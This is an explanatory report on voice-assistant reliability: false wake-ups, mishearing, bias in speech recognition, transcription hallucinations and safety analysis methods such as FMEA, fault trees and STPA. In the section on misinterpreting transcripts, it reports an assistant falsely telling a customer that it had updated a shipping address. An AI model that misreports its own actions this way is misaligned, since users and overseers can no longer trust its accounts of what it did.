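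Alexa's interval is still too narrow, because its mistaken wakes came in clusters. It had none in 24 hours of one network's news and 22 in 24 hours of *Wall Street Journal* text. If the rate were constant, the variance of the counts (a measure of their spread) would be close to their average of 7.7 per sample, but it is about 40.

Clusters can arise when a programme repeats the same phrase. In a separate test with German audio, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, was easily confused with "Amazon". Ten activations caused by one phrase are weaker evidence about speech in general than ten unrelated ones. A more cautious calculation treats each of the 13 samples as a single observation and bases the interval on how much they differ. This widens Alexa's interval from 0.26–0.39 to about 0.16–0.48 an hour. Siri's nine events show no such clustering, but nine are hardly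 enough to reveal it.

Chance may also explain the *Riverdale* figure, in which case the series may contain nothing especially likely to wake an Echo Dot. Three of the Boston combinations averaged about 0.4 mistaken wakes an hour. Even if each combination's rate were the same in every series, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of the three reached ten mistaken wakes in one of the twelve series.

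### Why the teams disagreed about repeatability

The two studies seem to contradict each other on how consistently the same audio wakes a device by mistake. Dubois and colleagues found that most mistaken wakes occurred in fewer than a quarter of their runs, while Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of those on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays.

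A device never receives exactly the same input each time a recording is replayed. The loudspeaker and microphone add a little noise, and the software may cut the sound into short frames at slightly different points. These differences hardly matter for a sound that scores far above the operating threshold, but a sound that scores close to it can wake the device on one replay and not on another.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the teams selected events. For example, a set of recordings might contain 1,000 borderline sounds, each with a 2% chance of waking the speaker on any one play, and 20 strong ones with an 80% chance. Playing the recordings twice would catch about 40 of the borderline sounds and 19 of the strong ones. A researcher who kept them all would conclude that two thirds of false wake-ups are hard to repeat. Another researcher might replay each one ten times and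 discard those that never woke the speaker again. That would leave about 7 borderline sounds and the same 19 strong ones, so nearly three quarters would look repeatable, even though the speaker and the recordings were the same.

An engineer looking for a fault needs false wake-ups that recur. A count of how often a household's speaker wakes by mistake should also include those that never recur, because they can still send speech to a server.

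The discarded events may also explain part of the gap between the two HomePod rates, 0.38 and 0.029 an hour, but probably not all of it. Of the 51 events in the Boston tests, about nine recurred in more than three quarters of the runs. Those nine alone amount to 0.067 an hour, more than twice the rate the other team found for all of its repeatable events. Different programmes, different software versions and chance could each have contributed to the rest of the gap.

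On the Echo Dots, some mistaken wakes that had occurred in both original plays in November became rare in the replays the following February. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Amazon's devices adapt to the sounds they pick up, possibly by building voice profiles. Some decline would be expected anyway, because a sound that wakes a speaker twice in a row has often done so by chance. But that would apply equally to the other brands, whose wakes declined less, so Amazon may also have updated its detector during the winter.

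### Searching for phrases that resemble a wake word

Playing television is a slow way to find the sounds that fool a detector, since most hours contain none. Schönherr and colleagues also searched a pronouncing dictionary, which lists words as sequences of speech sounds, for the ones closest to each wake word. They measured closeness with a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another:

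distance = (s × substitutions + d × deletions + i × insertions) ÷ number of sounds in the wake word

The factors s, d and i are the weights for replacing, removing and adding a sound. The values that best matched the speakers' behaviour were 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24, so an extra sound adds far less to the distance than a missing or wrong one. "Alexa" has six sounds, roughly *uh-l-eh-k-s-uh*. Removing the *k* and adding an *n* at the end gives "a lesson", one of the phrases that woke the speaker. Its distance from "Alexa" is (1.30 + 0.24) ÷ 6, or about 0.26.

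Unlike that example, the full method gives different sound changes different weights. Replacing one vowel with another should count less than replacing it with a consonant. To estimate these weights, the team used a separate speech recogniser to measure how much worse a recording matched its transcript after they changed a single sound in the transcript.

They then had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. A word woke a device in 826 cases, and the distance could plausibly explain 255 of them. For "Alexa" there were 52 such words, and 24 of them were among the 100 words closest to it. A hundred words picked at random would most likely have included none, and the 100 closest by a distance without special weights included nine. For "Cortana", however, the distance without special weights did slightly better than the weighted one.

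Among short word sequences from the dinner-party transcripts, the search also found "my cereal", which woke Siri, and "fresh parmesan", which woke the speaker listening for "Amazon".

Playing such a list to every new version of its software would take a manufacturer far less time than playing hundreds of hours of television. But a detector that passes could still wake by mistake in other ways, since the distance could not explain more than two thirds of the 826 cases. Pronunciation and background sound matter as well as the words. When Dubois and colleagues read many of the captions aloud, they often could not wake the speaker again.

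The number of confusable phrases does not give a failure rate either, because people say some of them every day and others hardly ever. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, the 2022 journal version by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, announces a public collection of more than 350 verified triggers, whereas the 2020 version announced more than 1,000. The size of such a list evidently depends on what its compilers decide to include.

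The same idea can help a company choose a wake word. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) describes a model that places similar-sounding words close together, so that a designer can estimate how easily a candidate would be confused with the rest of the vocabulary. "Anne" would be a poor choice because it sounds like "and". "Anastasia" would be better. How often a wake word is misheard also depends on the language being spoken. In the same episodes of *Modern Family*, Schönherr and colleagues counted nine false wake-ups for "Computer" in the English version and one in the German version. The Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often woke the speaker listening for "Echo".

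### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The rates above describe speakers running 2019 and 2020 software and are not a guide to what a buyer should expect today. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues warn on their project page that their examples may no longer work because companies keep changing the systems. No independent team appears to have published a comparable hourly rate for 2025 or 2026 speakers. The Boston laboratory has since been developing tools for testing connected devices on a larger scale, according to Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale*.

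Some developers have published their own figures, but these don't measure how often a device wakes by mistake. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) used 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant. Human reviewers had labelled 1,309 of them, or 36%, as unintentional. That share depends on how much people use the assistant as well as on how often it wakes by mistake. If a device wakes by mistake once a day, the share is 33% when its owner makes two requests a day and 5% when the owner makes nineteen. The Samsung collection may also contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, because only 100 of its 2,358 intentional activations were free of problems such as background noise or unclear pronunciation.

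*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) reports an even higher share. In its sample of requests that a mobile assistant could not handle, about 71% of the labelled examples were unintended activations. But the researchers had removed duplicates, so a phrase that occurred a thousand times counted as much as one that occurred once. They also started from failed requests, which leaves out every false wake-up that the assistant answered.

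*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) is more relevant to follow-up windows, because it tests software that decides whether speech is meant for a device. The software's developers report a false-trigger rate of 2.1%, which rises to 7.8% with a television on. Converting these percentages to hourly rates requires knowing how many decisions the software makes per hour. At 7.8%, it would trigger falsely about 8 times an hour if it judged 100 stretches of speech in that time, and about 47 times if it judged 600.

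A new independent test could reuse most of the 2020 procedure, but it would need a different way of counting. Both teams looked for activations without a wake word, but users often want these on a speaker with a follow-up window. One false wake-up can also lead to further replies through that window, so the tester would have to record separately how many times the television started an exchange and how many further lines the speaker answered before it stopped listening.

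## Measuring what a device mishears after it wakes

After a speaker has woken, it has to turn the next few seconds of sound into words. Engineers usually score this step by the *word error rate*. They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, give the standard formula:

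word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose a user says "Could you please turn the heater off now", and the transcript reads "Would you turn a heater off now". Two of the eight words are wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 37.5%, but the device still turns the heater off. If the transcript reads "Could you please turn the heater on now", the rate is only 12.5%, but the device turns the heater on. The harmless transcript therefore has three times the error rate of the one that reverses the request. The rate also depends on the length of the request, so the same mistake in "turn the heater off" would give a rate of 25%.

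Word error rate can exceed 100% because words the recogniser adds count as errors. It can't be calculated when the recogniser produces text from silence, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. For languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, researchers count characters instead of words.

Some researchers also score how close a transcript's meaning is to what the speaker said. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, used two such scores and found that both mostly fell as the word error rate rose, so the scores added little information. They were mainly useful for identifying poor transcripts that still conveyed part of what the speaker meant. A similarity score may also miss an error such as "on" in place of "off", because the spoken sentence and the transcript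 are both about switching the same heater.

### Counting wrong actions

For a device that acts on speech, a better measure is the *wrong-action rate*, the share of requests that end in an action the user did not ask for. Some wrong actions matter far more than others, so they should also be weighted by severity. Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of its software with 1,000 requests each. Version A plays the wrong song 30 times. Version B plays the wrong song 10 times and unlocks a door twice when the user wanted it locked. B has the lower wrong-action rate, 1.2% against 3%. But if an unlocked door is 100 times as bad as a wrong song, B's weighted total is 210 and A's is 30.

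The weights are a matter of judgement. In this example, B is worse whenever an unlocked door is more than ten times as bad as a wrong song. If a manufacturer publishes its counts for each kind of action, readers can apply their own weights. Actions set off by the television need a separate count per hour, because nobody made a request.

A device that refused every request would have a wrong-action rate of zero, so a tester also has to count how many tasks it completes and how much extra talking it requires. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose such a test in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street". The tester runs the request twice, once with the original recording and once with silence in place of "fifteen", and keeps everything else the same.

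The test scores whether the assistant reaches the goal separately from whether it breaks a rule on the way. If the assistant sends the package to number fifty instead of fifteen, then cancels and reorders after the user objects, it reaches the goal but still fails the test. It also fails if it guesses "fifteen" correctly without having heard it, since the next guess could be wrong. Ivry and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with invented counts, not measurements of real assistants.

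### How a request turns into the wrong action

"Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in their endings, which a clattering pan can easily drown out. Which words sound alike also depends on the speaker. Many Americans pronounce "pen" and "pin" the same way, so a recogniser can only distinguish them by context.

Context does little to help a device recognize a rare name. In *τ-Voice* (2026), Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues tested voice assistants with simulated customers who called to return goods or change bookings. Many calls failed at the identity check because the assistant got a name or email address wrong, even after the customer spelled it out. A home speaker has the same difficulty with an unusual surname in the contact list.

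Recordings often lose the start or end of a request. Of the 2,358 intentional activations that Saraswat and colleagues collected, 373, or 16%, had cut-off audio. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a recogniser may complete such a fragment with likely words that nobody said, and that the difference between "delete" and "delete all" could be serious. An assistant can also act before the user has finished. If someone says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", the assistant may send the order before hearing the correction.

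Speech recognisers often mishear very short requests, even when the recording is complete. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on English utterances of fewer than six words and found word error rates from 39% to 74%. Human listeners averaged 4.7% across the benchmark. Many commands to a smart speaker, such as "stop" or "next", are this short. However, the recognisers received these clips without context, whereas a smart speaker's software can use the fact that a timer is ringing to predict "stop".

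When two people talk, a device can transcribe every word correctly and still take the wrong action. If a bystander says "fifty" after the user says "fifteen", the assistant may treat it as a correction. *Still Between Us?* (2026) presents a benchmark for such interruptions, and Ivry and colleagues cite it as evidence that voice assistants make this mistake. In the Portland recording, the device took background talk as answers. Television dialogue can also produce a clean, valid transcript with no sign that the speech wasn't meant for the device.

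An assistant can also misinterpret a correct transcript. Ray and colleagues had two raters examine 91 failed calls, and the raters blamed 29 on the assistant's faulty reasoning and 26 on its transcription. In another call, the assistant told the customer that it had updated the shipping address when it had changed nothing. A word error rate would not detect faulty reasoning or a false claim like this one.

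### Who gets misheard most

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the software got at least half the words wrong, making the transcript unusable, in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

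Newer recognisers make fewer errors, but large gaps between groups of speakers remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. All nine made the most errors for Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are far below those of 2020, partly because read prompts are easier to transcribe than interviews, but the rate for Black speakers is about three times the rate for white speakers, compared with less than twice in 2020.

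A ratio can mislead when reported alone. The recogniser with the smallest ratio in the test, 1.6, had an error rate of 42% for Black speakers. It was the fairest by that measure only because its error rates were high for every group.

Accents also affect assistants that answer speech directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly in a General American accent and 88.1% in a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both systems gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented questions.

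In most tests, recognisers make more errors on children's speech than on adults', but the size of the gap depends heavily on the recordings. Among the seven recognisers in Tay and colleagues' test, the lowest error rate for English-speaking children was 18.2%, while the highest for English speakers over 50 was 2.9%. For Chinese speakers over 50, error rates ranged from 19% to 53%. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports error rates of 5% to 24% on one collection of Dutch children's speech and 70% to 111% on another. A manufacturer that quotes a single figure for "children" therefore needs to say which children it tested and what they were doing.

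Training a recogniser on the kind of voices it will hear can reduce its errors. In *KIRA* (2026), a system for screening children's reading, further training on child speech cut one recogniser's error rate from 13.9% to 8.8%.

For people with speech impairments, how often a device mishears them depends mostly on how severe the impairment is. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on speakers with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speech. The best services got only 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild cases, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severe ones. The study had only eight speakers, four of them in the severe group, so the percentages could change considerably with other participants.

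Speech recognition has also improved more slowly for dysarthric speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech. According to *Cripping AI* (2026), voice systems also often cut off people who stutter before they have finished speaking.

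Tests on impaired speech can also overstate a recogniser's accuracy if they reuse sentences from its training data. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes a recogniser that had a character error rate of 7.81% in a recent competition, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. The recogniser's error rate was 2.58% on sentences that had appeared in its training data and 6.42% on new ones.

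### Text that nobody spoke

Some recognisers write whole sentences when there is no speech to transcribe. The best-studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. In 2024 Koenecke and other researchers ran it on more than 13,000 clips from recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Koenecke's team classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence. Speakers who paused for longer had more invented text in their transcripts.

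Whisper produces each word partly from the sound and partly from the words it has already written. When the sound contains little information, it relies mainly on the earlier words and writes a common phrase such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli tested this with 1,810 clips that contained no speech. The large-v3 version wrote words for 97% of the music clips, 90% of the clips of other sounds and 62% of the silent clips. The silent clips were 42 combinations of noise level and length, not a sample of real rooms, so the 62% figure can't be used to predict how often Whisper would write words in a quiet kitchen.

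Other published rates for the same version vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40% on non-speech audio, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate depends on which sounds are tested and what counts as invented text. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's rate for silence rises from 62% to 100%.

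Newer recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

A recogniser that invents fewer words from noise may also miss real speech. One version of Whisper, retrained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for 9% of the non-speech sounds in Zolkepli's test. But it recovered 41% of the phrases people had actually spoken, compared with 70% for the original large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which a voice says the commonly invented phrases. This cut inventions on silence to 2.4% and raised the recovery of spoken phrases to 83%.

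A smart speaker normally transcribes only after waking, and a filter may discard audio without speech before it reaches the recogniser. Invented text is therefore most likely to matter after a false wake-up or during a follow-up window, when the microphone is open and nobody is talking to the device. The tests above cover only the recogniser, so they do not show how often a complete speaker would invent text.

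### When a language model repairs a request, and when it invents one

The same tendency to prefer likely text also corrects many mistakes. In simplified form, a recogniser with a language model scores each candidate sentence like this:

score = fit to the sound × likelihood of the words

If the sound fits "turn the heather off" slightly better than "turn the heater off", taking into account how likely each sentence is corrects the error, because hardly anyone says the first one. But it can also cause an error. Suppose that on winter mornings a household asks for the heater to go "on" nine times for every time it says "off". One morning somebody says "off" just as a door slams, and the remaining sound fits "off" three times better than "on". "On" still wins by nine to three, although the sound alone would have given the right answer.

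Ginjala and colleagues found both effects. When they added noise as loud as the speech, the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which contains a large language model, rose only from 4.7% to 7.4%. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, it rose to 34%. But Whisper large-v3 transcribed an Indian-accented speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". It had a higher error rate on Indian accents than the smallest Whisper version tested, and half its errors were added words.

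All five recognisers built on large language models added far fewer words than Whisper large-v3 did on the same accent, so these results don't show that larger language models invent more. The researchers suspect that how a recogniser compresses sound before interpreting it matters more than the size of its language model.

The assistant's own language model may be able to repair a request that the speech recognizer got wrong. If the transcript says "turn off the hall might light" and the home has a hall night light, the model can work out the likely meaning. It can't do this with a misheard address such as "fifty Oak Street", because the transcript already makes sense. A garbled transcript at least gives the assistant a reason to ask again. A repair that turns nonsense into a sensible but wrong request is worse than no repair, because it removes that reason.

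Language models also need enough sound to work with. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, the four services based on language models did no better than the others on severe dysarthria. The error rate of one of them, GPT-4o, fell from 60% to 53% when the researchers told it to transcribe word for word, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages.

For every request, a tester can keep a human transcript, the machine's transcript and a record of the action. Comparing them shows when the device acted correctly despite a wrong transcript, and when it misinterpreted a request it had transcribed correctly. This comparison isn't possible with speech-to-speech models, which go from sound to spoken reply without an intermediate transcript, so the tester can only check whether the action matches what the user said.

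### Testing spoken assistants in noise

*τ-Voice* measures whether voice models complete customers' tasks. Simulated customers call a shop, an airline and a telephone company with 278 tasks in total, and a call succeeds only if the company's records end up correct and the customer has received the necessary information. Ray and colleagues tested voice models that OpenAI, Google and xAI had released between December 2025 and February 2026. The models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American voices and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks when it communicated in writing.

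The researchers also added each difficulty separately to the 114 shop tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Background noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and side remarks added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

A difference of four points is about five calls, so the small drops for noise and xAI's apparent gain from interruptions could be chance. The 18-point drop for xAI with accents is less likely to be chance. But the accents came from synthetic voices, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. When Tay and colleagues compared real and synthetic child speech with the same words, Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on the real voices and 3.7% on the synthetic ones.

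*τ-Voice* also scores how well the models ignore coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to somebody else. OpenAI's model scored 6%, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. On a separate score for responding when it should, OpenAI's model got 100% and Google's 69%. This is similar to the trade-off between false and missed wake-ups, but it arises mid-conversation.

*MSI-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model reports that it could not hear something. In 96 English cases, the model needed information from background speech while somebody else talked in the foreground. When the background was eight decibels louder than the foreground, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the information in 62.5% of cases, and human listeners averaged 98.5%. When the background was eight decibels quieter, both recovered it in only about 16%. Gemini reported 44% of its misses with the louder background and 6% with the quieter one, so its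 unreported misses rose from 20 to 76. GPT Realtime 2.1 reported about half of its misses at every level.

Two other benchmarks come closer to household devices. WearVox, which *JOVE ICE* (2026) uses to evaluate software for AI glasses, includes side conversations that a device should ignore and requests that need an app or service. *Audio2Tool* (2026) adds chatter, machine hum and sudden noises to spoken commands, and models do much worse on it as the noise increases. Both check whether the model proposes the right command, but according to Ivry and colleagues, neither verifies that the command runs and completes the task.

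None of these benchmarks reports how often a home speaker takes a wrong action. In *τ-Voice*, the best model failed 62% of its tasks under realistic conditions, but that figure includes both customers who got nothing done and customers whose orders the assistant changed wrongly.

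## Finding the harmful failures before release

Error rates measure how often a device makes the mistakes that testers thought to count. A manufacturer also has to find the mistakes that could hurt people or cost them money, ideally before any happen. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car making have faced this problem for decades, and a maker of home devices can borrow their methods.

A kitchen speaker might be able to order goods, unlock the front door and phone for help. An unwanted order costs money, and unlocking the door by mistake may let in a stranger. With an emergency call, the worst failure is usually not making it. A safeguard that makes the speaker slower to act could therefore prevent a mistaken unlocking but endanger someone who has fallen and needs help.

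### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works upwards from the parts of a product or the steps of a process, listing how each could fail, the likely causes and the effects. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*. With invented scores, part of the analysis for the kitchen speaker might look like this:

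| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Takes television speech for an order | Unwanted parcel | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Front door | Unlocks after a misheard request | A stranger can walk in | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Call for help | Doesn't recognise slurred speech | Nobody comes | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

The unwanted parcel ties with the unlocked door, and the missed emergency call ranks last, although it could lead to a death. This happens because the scores are multiplied. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is eight thirds as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the calculation mathematically flawed for this reason. Small changes also have uneven effects, since one more point of severity adds 64 to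 the parcel's number but only 24 to the door's. A team can avoid the problem by sorting failures by severity first and using the other scores only to separate failures of similar severity.

The scores may also be wrong. Speech recognition services got more than half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria, so a likelihood score of 2 for the missed call could be far too low for some of the people who most need the function.

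In a rare test of such an analysis, Shebl and colleagues compared two English hospital teams' lists of what could go wrong with two antibiotics against three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they had missed were omitted doses, the most common type in the reports. The teams' likelihood scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure, but this is weaker evidence against the teams because staff don't report everything.

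For a voice device, ordinary television dialogue could be the equivalent of the omitted dose. An analysis that checks how the microphone, the detector and the network connection might each break may miss it, because the device can fail on dialogue while all three work. A team can still list the dialogue as a cause of failure. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does something similar for medical software, listing "improper input" as a cause of wrong predictions alongside hardware failure and an unstable model.

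In *Privacy Risk Assessment of Smart Home System Based on a STPA–FMEA Method* (2023), ten experts scored 35 ways in which a smart home could lose control of private data, mostly through attacks. When the researchers added factors for the users' habits and the surroundings, none of the original five highest risks stayed in the top five. This suggests that analyzing the product alone can lead a manufacturer to work on the wrong problems. But the new ranking multiplies six more factors into a score that was already doubtful, and the researchers did not compare either ranking with real incidents.

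### A fault tree for an unwanted purchase

With a fault tree, the engineer works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator in *Fault Tree Handbook*. Where causes join, an AND gate means all of them must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

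Suppose a television programme contains a sentence that sounds like an order, as in the dollhouse broadcast of 2017. For the kitchen speaker to buy something, all four of these events have to occur. The probabilities are invented:

- The speaker wakes: 0.3.
- The software reads the sentence as an order: 0.2.
- The household has voice purchasing enabled: 0.5.
- No confirmation step stops the order: 0.05. This event has an OR gate beneath it. Either the household has no confirmation step (0.03), or it has one and the software takes some other sound for a "yes" (0.02).

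Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0015. If the programme reaches 100,000 homes with such a speaker, 30,000 speakers wake and 6,000 of them classify the sentence as an order. Purchasing is enabled in 3,000 of those homes, and 150 orders go through.

The tree is useful even without numbers. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines a *minimal cut set* as a smallest set of events that together cause the unwanted one. This tree has two, which both contain waking, misreading and enabled purchasing and differ only in how the order gets past confirmation. Preventing any of the three shared events would prevent the purchase. Always requiring confirmation would remove one cut set but leave the other, in which the television supplies the "yes".

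An organisation may also avoid estimating probabilities after an unwelcome result. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from making more such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on FMEA and other methods that do not use probabilities.

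### Where the multiplication fails

Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result only if each one applies to the homes left after the previous step. A manufacturer that measures each probability separately across all homes can get the wrong result even if every measurement is accurate.

Suppose half the households keep the speaker next to the television, where the sound is loud and clear. These speakers wake with probability 0.5 and, once awake, interpret the sentence as an order with probability 0.35. In the other homes, where the sound is faint, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2, but 8,750 speakers next to a television and 250 of the others now interpret the sentence as an order, for a total of 9,000 instead of 6,000. With the last two probabilities unchanged, this results in 225 purchases instead of 150.

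The confirmation step may add to the error. The 0.02 might come from a test in a quiet room, but the television is on when a broadcast triggers an order.

Dependence between homes is a separate problem, which doesn't change the average of 150 orders but can greatly change the number on a given evening. If each speaker responded independently, the count would nearly always fall between about 125 and 175. But the speakers hear the same sentence and run the same software, so the 0.2 could mean that one such sentence in five makes all 750 speakers that wake place an order, while the rest lead to no orders.

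These failures also happen on many devices at once. Suppose a line in a drama made 150 smart speakers phone for help. Spread over a year, the false calls would come about once every two or three days, but within one minute they could fill an emergency centre's lines while real callers waited. The average rate per device would be the same in both cases, so a manufacturer also needs to estimate how many devices one event could trigger.

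Engineers encountered common-cause failures long before smart speakers. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The cars did this on a car ferry, so they all disabled themselves, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear them. At Meta's 2025 demonstration, the glasses failed together in much the same way when they answered one chef's command.

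A single event can also defeat several safeguards in one device. Say the speaker asks for spoken confirmation and also checks who is talking, and each safeguard lets through 5% of unwanted orders. If they failed independently, both would fail in 0.25% of cases. A fault tree can account for a shared cause by including it as a separate event, and PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* lists several models for doing this. In the simplest, the beta-factor model, the engineer assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from the shared cause. If that share is one fifth, the shared cause defeats both safeguards in 1% of cases, and separate failures coincide in another 0.16%. The total, 1.16%, is almost five times the figure for independent failures. But estimating the share requires records of safeguards failing together, which a new product doesn't have.

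The event that creates a danger may also disable the protection against it. In an aircraft incident that Leveson and Thomas describe, a battery malfunction produced smoke and cut power to the valves that should have cleared it. A kitchen speaker can fail in a similar way if the fire or storm that makes someone call for help also cuts off its electricity or internet.

### Harm without a broken part

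The rental cars had no broken components, and their anti-theft device worked as specified, but its designers had not considered that a car might be on a ferry. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a method for finding such cases. Its users treat safety as a control problem and ask which commands could do harm, in which circumstances, and why the system might give them anyway.

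The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the error to the software's *process model*, its internal picture of the world, which wrongly had the spacecraft on the ground. Similarly, when a film character says "unlock the door" and the kitchen speaker unlocks it, the recogniser and the lock may both have worked perfectly, but the speaker's process model wrongly includes a user who has made a request.

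The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which system states, called hazards, could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and describing them without naming a component or using words such as "unintended". For example, the team would list "The front door is unlocked when no resident wants it open" rather than "The microphone picks up the television", which is only one possible cause and may distract the team from others.

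A loss can be anything that matters to the people affected, so money and privacy can count as well as injury. The manufacturer may need to work out its own list of losses, since *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) notes that few formal classifications of harm use voice assistants as a case. It also cites an experiment in which voice assistants damaged the self-esteem of marginalised users. A team thinking only about locks and purchases would probably miss that effect.

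In the second step, the team draws the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. The resident asks the assistant to act, the assistant sends a command to the lock, and the lock reports its position. The assistant then tells the resident the result.

The third step is to go through every command and ask how it could do harm. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an application of STPA to a medical robot, gives the usual possibilities: a system can omit a necessary action, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or act for the wrong length of time. For the kitchen speaker, the team might write:

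| Command | Omitted | Harmful when given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order goods | Medicine doesn't arrive | Television dialogue buys a dollhouse | The order goes out after the household has bought the item elsewhere | A weekly order continues after the user cancels it |
| Unlock the door | An ambulance crew can't get in | A line in a film opens the house | The door opens before anyone has seen who is outside | The door stays unlocked all night |
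| Call for help | Someone who has fallen gets no call | A scream in a film calls an ambulance | The call starts only after several questions | The call ends before the person has given the address |

In the last step, the team looks for possible causes of each of these, including wrong feedback and commands that are sent but not carried out. It then turns those causes into requirements that testers can check.

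*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2026) applies the method to open-source software that lets AI assistants control lights, locks and alarms in homes with Loxone equipment. In the most alarming finding, the software reported to the assistant that it had carried out a lock request but never sent the command. A resident could ask the assistant to lock the front door, hear that it was done and leave with the door unlocked.

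The analysis also found a 780-line module for obtaining the user's consent, which none of the software's 27 functions used. Because the lock function sent nothing, a misunderstood request could not make it open a door. Repairing only the lock function would have made this possible, so the two faults need fixing together. The analysis gives both the highest priority.

A careful programmer could have found the lock fault by reading the code. Another of the document's scenarios is a better argument for STPA. While a resident is still outside, an assistant starts a "Good Night" routine that locks the doors, closes the blinds and arms the alarm. Only part of the routine takes effect, but even if every device did what the routine requires, the resident would be locked out.

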